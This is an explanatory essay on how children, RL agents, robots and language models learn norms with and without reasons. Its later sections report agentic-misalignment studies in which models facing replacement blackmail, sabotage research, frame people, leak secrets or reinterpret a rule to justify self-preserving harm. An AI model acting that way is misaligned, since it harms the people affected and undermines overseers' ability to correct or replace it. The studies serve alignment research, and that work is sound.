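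Some children therefore inferred a standard for someone else from one person's pointless act, without being given a label, a rule or a reason. This is evidence that people can extend a norm before they know what it is for. It also shows how such learning goes wrong, because there was no norm about dragging bark. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that when an act has no obvious goal, children take the act itself to be the point and conclude that this is how one does it. They don't think children treat every deliberate act this way.

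The effect was modest. Even after a deliberate demonstration, the children who saw junk didn't object to the puppet's version about three-quarters of the time. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some may have been too shy to speak up. A child who said "Not like this!" might also have thought the puppet had misunderstood a game, without believing that everyone ought to drag bark in a certain way.

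People also copy steps that serve no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, placed a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor slid a bolt off the top, poked a stick into the hole beneath it and struck a false ceiling, none of which helped. She then opened a door at the front and fished out the prize. Of 100 visitors who watched her and then got the prize themselves, 84 copied some or all of the useless steps. Only 18 of the 121 visitors who got the prize without watching her did any of them. Adults copied about as much as children, and none of the visitors knew they were in an experiment.

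Researchers disagree about why people copy the extra steps. Some think the copier believes the steps help to release the prize. Others think the copier wants to be like the other person, or believes the steps are the proper way to open the box. Only the last explanation makes over-imitation a case of norm learning.

Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested whether children's copying depends on liking the person they copy. Five-year-olds watched one experimenter tear up a colleague's drawing and another comfort her with a new one. One of the two then opened a puzzle box with several useless steps, and the children copied the wrongdoer as much as the helper. Copying fell in both groups after the other experimenter opened the box without those steps. Children who had learned the useless steps from the wrongdoer now performed them no more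 than children who had seen no demonstration, but those who had learned them from the helper still performed them more. Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children first copy without much thought, and consider whom they want to follow once they see that there is a choice.

Copying everything is often sensible at a puzzle box, where a useless tap wastes a second but a missing step might mean losing the prize. False norms can do more harm because they also affect other people, as when children told the puppet off.

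### Reasons that go unsaid

Children may have a reason for a norm even if they have never heard one. In *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* (2018), Mammen and colleagues asked pairs of three- and five-year-olds to identify and punish someone who had broken a norm. When the culprit had put a yellow toy in a green box, the children mostly justified the punishment by stating the rule, for example "He must put yellow toys in the yellow box". When the culprit had done something like stealing, they mostly just said what he had done, for example "He stole", without adding that one must not steal, presumably because each child assumed that the other already agreed.

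Someone who learned norms only by listening to these children would hear the rule about the boxes but not why anyone sorts toys by color. About theft, they would hear part of the deciding fact, since "stole" implies that the thing belonged to someone else, but neither the rule nor its purpose. People may say less about norms when they share them more firmly.

This makes it harder to interpret the evidence that people learn norms without explanations. A four-year-old whose toys have been snatched has some idea of what a norm against stealing protects, even if no adult has explained it to her. She may rely on that idea when she applies the norm to a new case. The ribbon and bark experiments avoid this difficulty by using rules and actions with no obvious point, but they leave out the norms for which a purpose would matter most.

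### Practices that work though nobody knows why

Some traditions solve problems that their followers could not describe. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root containing compounds that release cyanide, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, boil the liquid, and leave the solid parts for two more days before baking them. Just boiling the roots would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but it would leave enough poison to cause harm over many years, too slowly for a cook to easily connect the harm to a skipped step.

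Henrich imagines a cook who concludes that the steps for preparing a food are meant to remove its bitterness. She finds a quicker way to do that and slowly poisons her family. Copying every step without asking why would have kept them safe. This is perhaps the best argument for faithful copying, because the cook went wrong by acting on a reason that was plausible but false.

Derex and colleagues reproduced part of this process in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). Participants adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each had a few attempts and passed their last settings to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chains, but participants' understanding of what made them fast did not improve.

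In a second version, participants could also pass on a written theory. The theories were often wrong or incomplete, and overall they did not make the wheels faster or improve later participants' understanding. The wheel's speed depended on how far the weights were from the center and how they were balanced around it. People who inherited a theory about only one of these factors tended to try settings that fitted it, and they understood the other factor less well. A mistaken reason can thus limit what a learner tries, just as a judge's mistaken reason can bind later courts.

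Neither example shows that copying works once circumstances change. Henrich reports that Portuguese traders took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa. This failure doesn't count against copying, because faithful copiers could have brought the methods with the plant. But if a Tukanoan family switched to a variety with almost no cyanide, they could safely skip days of work, and only someone who knew about the poison would have reason to think so. If the new variety had much more cyanide, the old steps might no longer be enough.

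The wheel also differs from most norms because participants saw a speed after every run, so they could keep the changes that helped and drop the rest. A community that wrongly forbids ribbons gets no such measurement, and a useless norm can last as long as a useful one if people copy both.

### Learning from what happens next

People sometimes see how their choices turn out. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, studied this in four experiments with 2,328 participants, who faced 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one option and weighing costs and benefits favored the other. An everyday example of such a conflict is whether to tell a friend the truth about his bad cooking. After each choice, participants read what had happened. For one randomly chosen group, going by costs and benefits always turned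 out well and following the rule turned out badly. For the other group, it was the reverse.

In the first experiment, the share of people who decided by weighing costs and benefits rose from 52% to 68% in the group where such choices succeeded, and fell from 56% to 44% in the other. Participants also applied what they had learned to new questions. In the second experiment, they divided £200 between ordinary medical research and a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development. Those who had seen cost-benefit choices succeed gave the charity about £98 on average, compared with £87 in the other group. In the last experiment, some effects appeared about two hours later in a study that seemed to come from different researchers, though Maier and colleagues tested this only for people whose earlier choices suggested that they had learned about ways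 of deciding.

Others seem to have learned whether it was better to act or to do nothing. Maier and colleagues fitted mathematical models of learning to each person's choices in the second experiment. When weighing costs had led to good outcomes, 89% of participants were best described as learning which way of deciding to trust. When following rules had led to good outcomes, only 28% were, and 67% seemed to have learned whether to act. That was a poor lesson because following the rule sometimes meant acting and sometimes didn't. Learners can tell from a bad outcome that something about their choice was wrong, but not which feature of it to avoid.

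These experiments also don't clearly support either side of the dispute about reasons. Nobody explained the norms to the participants, but seeing who gets hurt when someone breaks a rule can reveal part of what the rule is for. Because the experimenters decided which choices would turn out well, people facing the same dilemmas learned opposite lessons. Each group adapted well to the outcomes it saw but would have done badly under the other group's outcomes.

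How well a norm learned without reasons extends to new situations may depend on what the learner stores. A model-based learner predicts what an act will lead to this time, while a model-free learner repeats whatever has worked out well on average. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, by Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, found that people rely more on model-free learning when learning not to harm others than when learning to protect themselves. Someone who has learned through model-free learning that shooting people is bad may still hesitate to fire a prop gun on stage, where nobody can get hurt. Maier and colleagues used questions like this to look for model-free learning and found no difference between their two groups, but participants' predictions about new dilemmas did suggest model-based learning.

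### What an answer about a new case can measure

Every method of studying norm learning leaves some doubt about what the learner has understood. In *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) give the example of a toddler who moves a pawn one square forward, as the rules of chess allow, but who may not know that chess has rules. An infant who looks longer at an unusual act may be surprised by it without thinking it wrong. Interviews can show what children know about familiar norms, but they don't directly test whether the children feel bound by them. Schmidt and Rakoczy consider spontaneous protest the clearest sign that a child understands a norm, though a child who stays silent may understand it just as well.

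Even a clear protest doesn't show whether the child has extended the ribbon rule correctly, because the rule has no purpose that would determine where it applies. If the islanders had banned ribbons because loose ends catch in the machinery of their mill, the rule would apply to the purple visitor once she entered the mill, and a Glerk on the beach would do no harm by wearing one. If ribbons had instead been a sign of rank among Glerks, which only their elders might wear, the visitor could probably wear hers anywhere. When the labeled violators came from the smallest group, 42% of adults said the visitor was breaking the rule, and there is no way to tell whether they were right.

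## Agents and robots trained with and without explanations

Experiments with people leave some doubt about what the learners already knew. An artificial agent can start with no knowledge of norms, and experimenters can control everything it sees in training. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) used this control in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* to test whether explanations affect what a learner does when its examples don't show which feature matters.

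### Three features that always go together

The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earned rewards. In each episode, an agent stood in a small square room with four objects that could differ in color, shape and texture. It chose an object by walking onto it and scored a point if that object was the odd one out.

In training, three of the objects matched each other and the fourth differed from them in color, shape and texture. For example, three might be green striped squares and the fourth a red checkered triangle. An agent that walked onto the triangle scored its point whichever of these features it went by. The features were confounded, like the key and ownership at the bicycle rack.

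In the test, the unique color, shape and texture each belonged to a different object. The room might now hold a green striped square, a red striped square, a green striped triangle and a green checkered square. The first has no unique feature, and each of the others has just one, so an agent's choice showed which feature it used.

One group of agents trained on rewards alone. Three other groups also had to predict short sentences that the training program produced, and each group's sentences described a single feature. When an agent in the color group stood next to an object, the sentence named the object's color. After the agent chose an object, another sentence said that its color made the choice correct or incorrect. None of these sentences mentioned shape or texture. The sentences didn't affect which object earned the point, and the agents didn't need them during the test.

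| Feature | Agents without explanations that chose by it | Agents with explanations about it that chose by it |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The figures are averages over three training runs per group. An agent choosing at random would pick each object 25% of the time, so the agents without explanations favored color but did not always choose by it. These agents would have done no better than chance if the experimenters had wanted them to choose by shape.

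Predicting sentences could change which object an agent walked to because the parts of the network that predicted sentences and chose moves used the same internal memory. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the odd object was always unique in color, shape and texture, but these features were combined differently from one episode to the next. Red objects were sometimes triangles and sometimes squares, so an agent could predict the word "red" reliably only by picking out the color. Training on the sentences apparently made color easier to read from the shared memory, and the agent's choices then came to depend on color.

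The training rewards fitted all three features equally well, so the sentences determined how the agents extended what they had learned. The sentences would presumably have had the same effect if the experimenters had named a feature by mistake. They also stated no purpose, since picking the odd object serves none. They correspond only to the part of a justification that identifies which fact decides the case.

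### Explanations compared with other help

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped only by giving the agents more to learn from. They used easier versions of the task, in which the odd object was unique in only one way, so the rewards were enough, in principle, to teach the agent what to do. The relevant feature changed between episodes. Agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91% of the time in the flat room and 93% in a three-dimensional one, compared with 62% and 30% for agents trained without them.

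Other kinds of extra material did not have the same effect. Random sentences from unrelated rooms didn't help at all, and sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to what the agent was doing led to much slower learning. The agents in the flat room also learned to reconstruct the whole image, which gives them far more information than a sentence does, but this was not enough without explanations. These comparisons make it unlikely that any additional information would have worked equally well, although they come from the easier tasks, not the confounded one.

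Lampinen and colleagues say that explanations aren't strictly necessary, and that agents could potentially learn most of the tasks from enough data. When only color and an object's position ever mattered, agents learned just as fast without explanations. In the confounded task, the experimenters deliberately left out training episodes like those in the test. A few such episodes would have resolved the ambiguity, because a point for choosing the green triangle over the red square shows that shape matters more than color.

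In another task, the agents had to find out for themselves which feature earned points. That feature stayed the same for all four rounds of an episode but changed between episodes. In each of the first three rounds, the agent could use a magic wand to change one object's color, shape or texture, then pick an object and see whether it scored. The last round was worth ten times as much as each earlier one. Agents trained with explanations got the last round right 97% of the time in easy episodes and 90% in hard ones, while those trained without them stayed near 24%. A learner that can run such tests doesn't need someone to explain every new case, but these agents had only three features to test and could test them without harming anyone.

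### Learners that only watch

An agent that can try things out and collect rewards has an advantage over a learner that only watches footage. In a follow-up, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the confounded test with learners that never acted during training. As in the behavioral cloning discussed earlier, these learners were trained to predict the moves of an expert, here a hand-written program. Those that also predicted explanations about shape mostly chose the uniquely shaped object in the test, and explanations about the other features had the corresponding effect.

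The follow-up also contains good evidence that agents can learn without explanations. In one experiment, the learners watched an expert work with five quantities, some of which affected others. The expert changed each quantity in turn to see what happened, then used what it had found to raise a target quantity. In all the training examples, the fourth quantity had no effect on the fifth. In the test, it was the main influence on the fifth. The learners still discovered this by copying the expert's method, and they earned close to the highest possible reward without any explanations.

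The learners succeeded partly because the demonstrations were so varied. The original training set covered 1,277 patterns of influence. When Lampinen and colleagues cut this to 428, the learners did worse on new patterns, and with 195 they did poorly. Learners that could only observe during the test also did much worse than those that could experiment. Footage of people carefully testing what happens might therefore teach a useful method, at least where the testing doesn't break a norm.

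In the confounded test, the expert's moves resemble footage, and the sentences resemble captions that identify which feature of each clip matters. But the experimenters' program wrote those sentences with access to the correct feature, whereas someone would have to supply the captions for film of a real street. In their 2022 paper, Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people could annotate recordings of what an agent did. They also suggest that trained models could describe what objects look like, but warn that such models may not identify the features that matter for the task. A caption such as "a man unlocks a red bicycle with a key" would list the features without showing which one matters.

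Color, shape and texture were also visible on the screen, whereas ownership usually is not. If every owner in the clips uses a key, a learner could predict the caption "he may take it because it is his" from the key alone. The word "red" worked in the experiment because the learner saw red objects of many shapes. Clips with captions about ownership would need similar variety, or a separate record of who owns what.

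Both experiments are a few years old, and their agents had to learn language from scratch through thousands of repetitions of similar sentences. A language model knows the words before it is trained on explanations, so the experiments are weak evidence of how many explanations it would need. In a small test in the follow-up, explanations helped a language model extend a method to a new feature.

### Rules for rooms and rules for owners

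Robots that learn actual norms differ in what they store, and this affects what they can do in a new place. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) taught norms to Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. They drove it to ten rooms on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. In each room, the robot could ask up to three yes-or-no questions, each about whether one of six actions was allowed, such as talking loudly, moving around or watching through its camera. An experimenter typed the answers, and the robot stored them in a table by action and kind of room.

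The table had no place for reasons, so when the experimenter said that quiet talking was not allowed in the first library but was allowed in the second, the robot recorded only that it was now less certain. The finished table has 18 entries based on one answer and six that combine conflicting answers. Together these account for all 30 questions the robot could have asked, so it seems that every time it asked about the same action in a second room of the same kind, it got the opposite answer. The experimenter based the answers on earlier studies of norms, so the conflicts may reflect disagreement between people more than differences between rooms. In either case, knowing the kind of room was not enough to determine what was allowed.

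A robot with this table could look up the library entries when it entered a third library, provided it recognized the room. It correctly identified four of the five rooms of a kind it had seen before. In a gym's changing room it would have no entries to look up, even though it had learned that it must not watch through its camera in a bathroom. Someone who knew that the bathroom norm protects people's privacy could work out, without asking, that it also applies in the changing room. Ayub and Wagner left it to later work to have the robot choose actions using the table, so its behavior in a new room remains untested.

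Tan and colleagues built a table-clearing robot that stores rules about ownership. People can give it a rule directly, or it can infer one from the objects they have allowed or forbidden it to handle. When someone forbids an action, the robot starts with a rule that prohibits the action for every object, then adds conditions until the rule no longer covers the permitted objects. Suppose the robot may not throw away Casey's red mug but may throw away a white paper cup that nobody owns. The rules "don't throw away red things" and "don't throw away owned things" both fit. If someone then stops the robot from throwing away Casey's white bowl, only the second rule covers both forbidden objects.

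Tan and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 20 colored blocks and three people, who owned five blocks each. The robot had to learn that it must not throw away anything someone owned, pick up anything that belonged to one particular person, or collect anything red. When it was told what was allowed with all 20 blocks and who owned them, its rules gave the right answer 99.5% of the time. When it was told what was allowed with only a quarter of the blocks, its rules were right 79% of the time, compared with 58% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. However, rules learned from so few examples often meant something quite different from the real ones, so the robot could be right about most blocks while using the wrong features.

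A rule about ownership can apply to an object the robot has never seen. After learning who owned half of the blocks, the robot judged ownership of the other half with about 90% accuracy, mainly because each person's blocks lay close together and their owner handled them more often. The rule would still apply in a new room, but an object's position and who handles it might no longer indicate who owns it. In a shared kitchen where everyone's mugs stand on the same shelf, the robot would still have a rule against throwing away someone's mug but might struggle to tell which mugs had owners.

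The advantage over Pepper's table comes mostly from the programmers, who gave the robot the concepts of ownership, color and location in advance, so it only had to choose from a short list of features. It could not learn a norm that depends on something outside the list, such as whether Casey has lent the mug to someone. The robot could also be misled about the facts. In a demonstration on a real robot, it refused when one user asked it to throw away an object that belonged to another. The user who had asked then claimed to be the only owner, and the robot threw the object away.

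The robot also doesn't know what ownership norms are for. Tan and colleagues say that a robot collecting trash should discard an empty soda can but keep an unopened one or a cherished photograph. If someone bought the soda, the rule against throwing away owned objects covers all three. People could add exceptions for empty cans, used napkins and dead batteries, but a robot that knew the rule is meant to let people keep what they still want or need could make a reasonable guess about an apple core without another exception.

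### A judge who gives reasons

Both robots could learn that an action was forbidden without learning why. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that learns from a "moral judge", who may be a person or a program. When the agent does something wrong, the judge tells it which duty it should have followed and which fact created that duty. The agent stores this as a default rule, which applies unless a higher-ranked rule overrides it. The method draws on a logic of reasons by Horty, whose work on precedent came up earlier.

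In their example, the agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them into the water. The table below follows an agent that starts with no rules.

| Situation | What the agent does | What the judge returns | What the agent changes |
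|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is drowning | Carries on with its delivery | Rescue, because someone is drowning | Adds "if someone is drowning, rescue them" |
| Someone is on the bridge | Walks into them | Wait, because someone is on the bridge | Adds "if someone is on the bridge, wait" |
| Someone is drowning, and someone on the bridge blocks the way | Picks one of the two rules at random, and waits | Rescue, because someone is drowning | Ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule |
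| The same again | Crosses to the drowning person | Nothing | Nothing |

A filter called a shield applies the rules by removing any move that conflicts with the duty the agent has settled on. In the third row, the shield blocks only the step onto the bridge, so the agent is free to choose any other move. If the agent can reach the drowning person without crossing the bridge, the two duties don't conflict, and it has to follow both.

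The agent learns the ranking only after it chooses wrongly. If it is equally likely to pick either rule, it has a one in eight chance of picking the rescue rule in all of its first three such conflicts. It would then have acted correctly every time without learning which duty comes first.

The judge's reason is most clearly useful when several facts are present at once. Suppose the judge said only "you should have rescued that person" in the third row. The agent couldn't tell whether the duty to rescue arose because someone was drowning, because someone was on the bridge, or because both were true. With ten such facts, there would be 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations, and the judge could identify the right one immediately by giving the reason. The agent could also learn it from more examples. If each irrelevant fact is present about half the time, each further case in which the agent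 should have rescued someone will rule out about half of the remaining irrelevant facts. But an agent that hears from the judge only when it does wrong gets each of those examples by failing to rescue someone.

The judge again returns a deciding fact as its reason, rather than a purpose. The two duties on the bridge have much the same purpose, to keep people from drowning. If the person in the water can swim for another minute, the agent could let the other person leave the bridge first and save both. The ranking doesn't allow for this, because neither rule mentions how long anyone can stay afloat. Someone would have to notice the omission and add a new fact and a new rule.

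### The bridge agent in practice

Baum and colleagues described the method without testing it. Dargasz (2025) built a first version in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent used separate neural networks to deliver the package, rescue people and predict which moves would push someone off the bridge. Once these were trained, Dargasz gave the agent 100 episodes of feedback from an automated judge. The agent learned both rules and ranked the rescue rule higher, as the judge did.

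Dargasz then ran 1,000 test episodes in a simulation with one person crossing the bridge and another who might fall into the water. The agent delivered its package every time. Someone was in the water in 631 episodes, and the agent rescued someone in all of them. Its duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and it pushed someone off the bridge 44 times. Dargasz attributes the pushes to the ranking, since the agent pushed people only when it had to get past them to reach a drowning person. She argues that this ranking is defensible if the judge can't tell how long the drowning person will last or how likely a collision is to push the other person in.

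These results show that the agent can learn and apply a ranked set of rules. They are weaker evidence that reasons help it extend those rules, because the test episodes posed the same conflict as the feedback episodes. The agent also received a direct signal when someone was drowning or on the bridge, which removed the fact gap. The judge was a program that already contained the correct rules, so the programmer could have copied them into the agent. Feedback would be more useful from human judges, who can often say what was wrong in a particular case even if they can't write out all their rules. Baum and colleagues expect that people's feedback may be inconsistent, and leave that problem for later research.

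Even with the judge's rules and ranking, the agent did not always do what the judge expected. The judge wanted it to stay off the bridge while anyone else was there, but the agent had learned only to avoid pushing people, so it sometimes walked onto an occupied bridge. When two people were in the water, the judge expected it to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest. Dargasz traces these differences to the rewards that trained the networks, which she had set separately from the judge's rules. The judge's reason, that someone is drowning, does not determine which of two drowning people to rescue first. An agent that knew the duty was meant to keep everyone alive might go to whoever had the least time left, who might be neither the first to fall in nor the nearest.

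## Language models taught the reasons for good conduct

The bridge agent learned its duties from scratch, but a language model is trained on text about drowning, theft and promises before anyone trains it to behave well. In this first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want. Some developers also write a long document about the conduct they expect, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The conversations are demonstrations, so they may fit several different lessons. In 2026 researchers at several organizations tested whether a model learns a better lesson from the conversations if it also learns the reasons for the conduct.

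### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trained on documents that discussed the intended conduct and the reasons for it. Other language models wrote these documents in the style of memos, research reports and blog posts.

The simplest experiment used chat transcripts in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with these preferences might favor cheap, widely available things, favor American things, or just like mild cheese. The transcripts can't show which, because price and country of origin vary together in them.

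Li and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that explained the cheese preferences. The documents for the first copy attributed the preferences to the value of affordability, and those for the second to attachment to America. The researchers then trained both copies on identical transcripts. The first model more often preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the second more often endorsed pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As with the sentences in the odd-one-out task, the stated reason determined how the learner extended an ambiguous set of examples.

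A model might come to favor affordable things just from reading documents that praise them. To check this, Li and colleagues trained some models on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese transcripts. These models showed the intended value less than models trained on both the documents and the transcripts. According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the preferences as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together.

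In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), a group outside the large AI companies, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They asked whether documents and transcripts together did more than the two did separately. If T is the share of answers that express the value, the extra effect is

T(both) − T(transcripts only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 50% with the documents, 45% with the transcripts and 65% with both. The extra effect of combining them is 65 − 45 − 50 + 40 = 10 percentage points. It would be zero if the combined figure were 55%, which is the 40% baseline plus 10 points from the documents and 5 from the transcripts.

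Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, which gave twelve results. The extra effect was clearly positive in six, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The Llama model showed it only for America, and a model called Nemo showed it only for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects "small and inconsistent". They trained each model only once and had to reconstruct parts of the original method, so some of the variation may be noise. Still, a reason that affects how one model extends a value to new situations may have little effect on another model.

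### An email agent that is about to be replaced

Neither cheese model was right or wrong, because affordability was no better a reason than patriotism. Li and colleagues' main experiment tested conduct that is easier to judge. A language model works as a company's email agent and reads in the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger. Researchers call the choice to do such harm agentic misalignment.

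Each fine-tuning example consisted of one question and one answer. The test was out-of-distribution because the agent used tools, had to read through a long record, and came across the opportunity for misconduct without anyone pointing it out. Behaving well also required it to accept its own replacement.

The documents for this experiment explained why an agent should not put its own survival above everything else. They discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that a good end justifies harmful means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

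Li and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B. They compared their method with fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant reasons about the intended conduct before it answers. The table gives the average rate of harmful choices that Li and colleagues reported and the rate that Baines and colleagues found when they tested the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5, reported | Qwen2.5, retested | Qwen3, reported | Qwen3, retested |
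|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor these conversations | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The retests closely match the original results, which is good evidence that the released models behave as Li and colleagues reported. But the conversations in the second row already include reasons, because the assistant reasons before it answers. The table therefore shows the benefit of adding documents to examples that already contain reasoning, not the benefit of having reasons at all. In another comparison, models trained on the documents and then on conversations without written reasoning did better than models trained only on conversations with written reasoning.

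Li and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (words or parts of words). The documents helped at every number of conversations. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a comparable result with the documents than without them, and Qwen3 needed 10 to 60 times fewer, depending on whether the conversations included reasoning. These ratios exclude the 41 million tokens of documents.

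With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well on this test without the explanatory documents as with them, and both versions came close to zero misconduct. Li and colleagues caution that harder situations might reveal a difference, because the test can't distinguish between models that nearly always pass.

### Five rules, explained or expanded

Li and colleagues tested whether explanations do anything that more detailed rules could not, a question the misalignment results leave open. They compared three versions of a specification that shared the same five rules. One stated the rules without reasons, another explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the explained version. The amount of training text was the same for all three, so the explained version could not benefit just from having more of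 it.

Both additions improved behavior in the email scenarios compared with the bare rules. The versions differed more clearly in how often models misused a rule by reinterpreting it to justify a harmful act. Li and colleagues measured this by examining the models' written reasoning.

| Specification | Misuse of rules, Qwen2.5 | Misuse of rules, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
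| The rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| The rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The Decoder describes a model that treated its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. In effect, the model made up a purpose for the rule and used it to justify doing harm. Henrich's imagined cook made a similar mistake when she concluded that the only purpose of preparing manioc was to remove its bitterness. A learner given rules without reasons may still try to work out their purpose and get it wrong.

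An explanation can prevent such a mistake by stating what the rule protects. A subrule can also prevent it, for example by stating that the agent's own replacement does not count as an irreversible action. But whoever writes the subrule has to anticipate that misreading, and the next model may find another one. This plausibly explains why explanations reduced misuse further, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The explanations also covered why the model should follow the rules, so they may have discouraged excuses without improving the model's understanding of each rule's purpose.

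Models trained on rules and subrules did better than those trained on bare rules in scenarios quite unlike their fine-tuning conversations, so the comparison does not support the claim that rules alone fail to extend to new situations. On Qwen3, subrules had already cut misuse to 2%, which left little for explanations to improve. A different writer might also have produced better subrules or worse explanations. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than a general principle such as behaving like an ethical human, so stating a high-minded purpose isn't enough. It adds that the study covered only one form of misconduct and did not test whether the improvements would survive reinforcement learning.

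### Refusals with and without ethical reasoning

Anthropic has also tested the value of reasons on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they reduced agentic misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4. The model's average rate of misconduct was initially 22% across three kinds of fictional scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

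The researchers first tried to reduce the misconduct by training the model on close copies of the test. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant had the chance to misbehave but did not. Training on these transcripts lowered the misconduct rate only to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues then generated new responses with an added instruction. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, work openly within the rules and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these reduced misconduct to about 3%. The gap was similar when they repeated some of the measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts.

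In both sets of examples, the assistant declined to misbehave, but in the second set it more often gave its ethical reasons. In one transcript from that set, the assistant notes that changing performance data would be falsification. It also thinks people are judging it by an unfair measure, and decides to raise this through proper channels. In a transcript generated without the added instruction, the assistant mostly lists the facts of the case and its own goals. A learner could easily take the transcript with ethical reasons as a lesson about honesty and the other as a lesson about that particular situation.

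The next dataset looked much less like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant only gives advice, and it has no tools and nothing at stake. Training on about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test that included ethical reasoning had reduced misconduct to about 1%. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced it by as much.

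The advice also gave better results on a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues also compare two models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on near-copies of the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

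Kutasov and colleagues left out steps in producing the advice to find out which ones mattered. When they skipped revising the users' questions, misconduct was 2%, which they could not distinguish from the full method's result. When they skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, misconduct was 19%. Claude's first drafts were therefore of very little use for training, even though it had been told to follow the constitution when writing them.

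Other experiments taught the reasons through documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories described how the characters reached their decisions, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations rather than blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure why the stories worked, and say any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work equally well. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

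They also found a benefit from variety alone. They added descriptions of tools that were never useful to some training conversations and made the background instructions more varied, but kept the users' requests the same. This produced a small but significant improvement on the misconduct tests without adding any explanation of why the conduct was right.

Rewarding good behavior can also improve a model's behavior in new areas. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report improvements on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas used in training. Explanations are thus one of several ways to broaden what a model learns, and the Anthropic studies do not compare them with the best version of every alternative.

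### What else changed along with the reasons

The added instruction and the final rewrite did more than add reasons. The responses may also have become clearer, more careful about facts or better at weighing the options. Kutasov and colleagues describe the rewrite as an improvement in quality. The fall from 15% to 3% therefore shows that better-reasoned examples worked better, but not how much of the fall came from the reasons.

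One could test this by writing two versions of the same responses, matched in action, tone, length and factual detail. One version would include the relevant ethical reasons, and the other would replace them with equally well-written remarks that are true but irrelevant to the decision. Lampinen and colleagues made roughly this comparison when they gave their agents true sentences unrelated to what the agents were doing. Kutasov and colleagues did not report an equivalent test.

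Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome because its constitution relies heavily on explaining values. It chose the tests in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained the models and used them to write much of the training material. The midtraining study is easier for outsiders to check because it used open models from other companies and released its code, data and trained models.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited number of scenarios, so a model that passes them all might still do serious harm in another. They worked mainly with two sizes of model and can't fully explain why the methods succeed. They also warn that other companies may get different results, and that explaining good conduct would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

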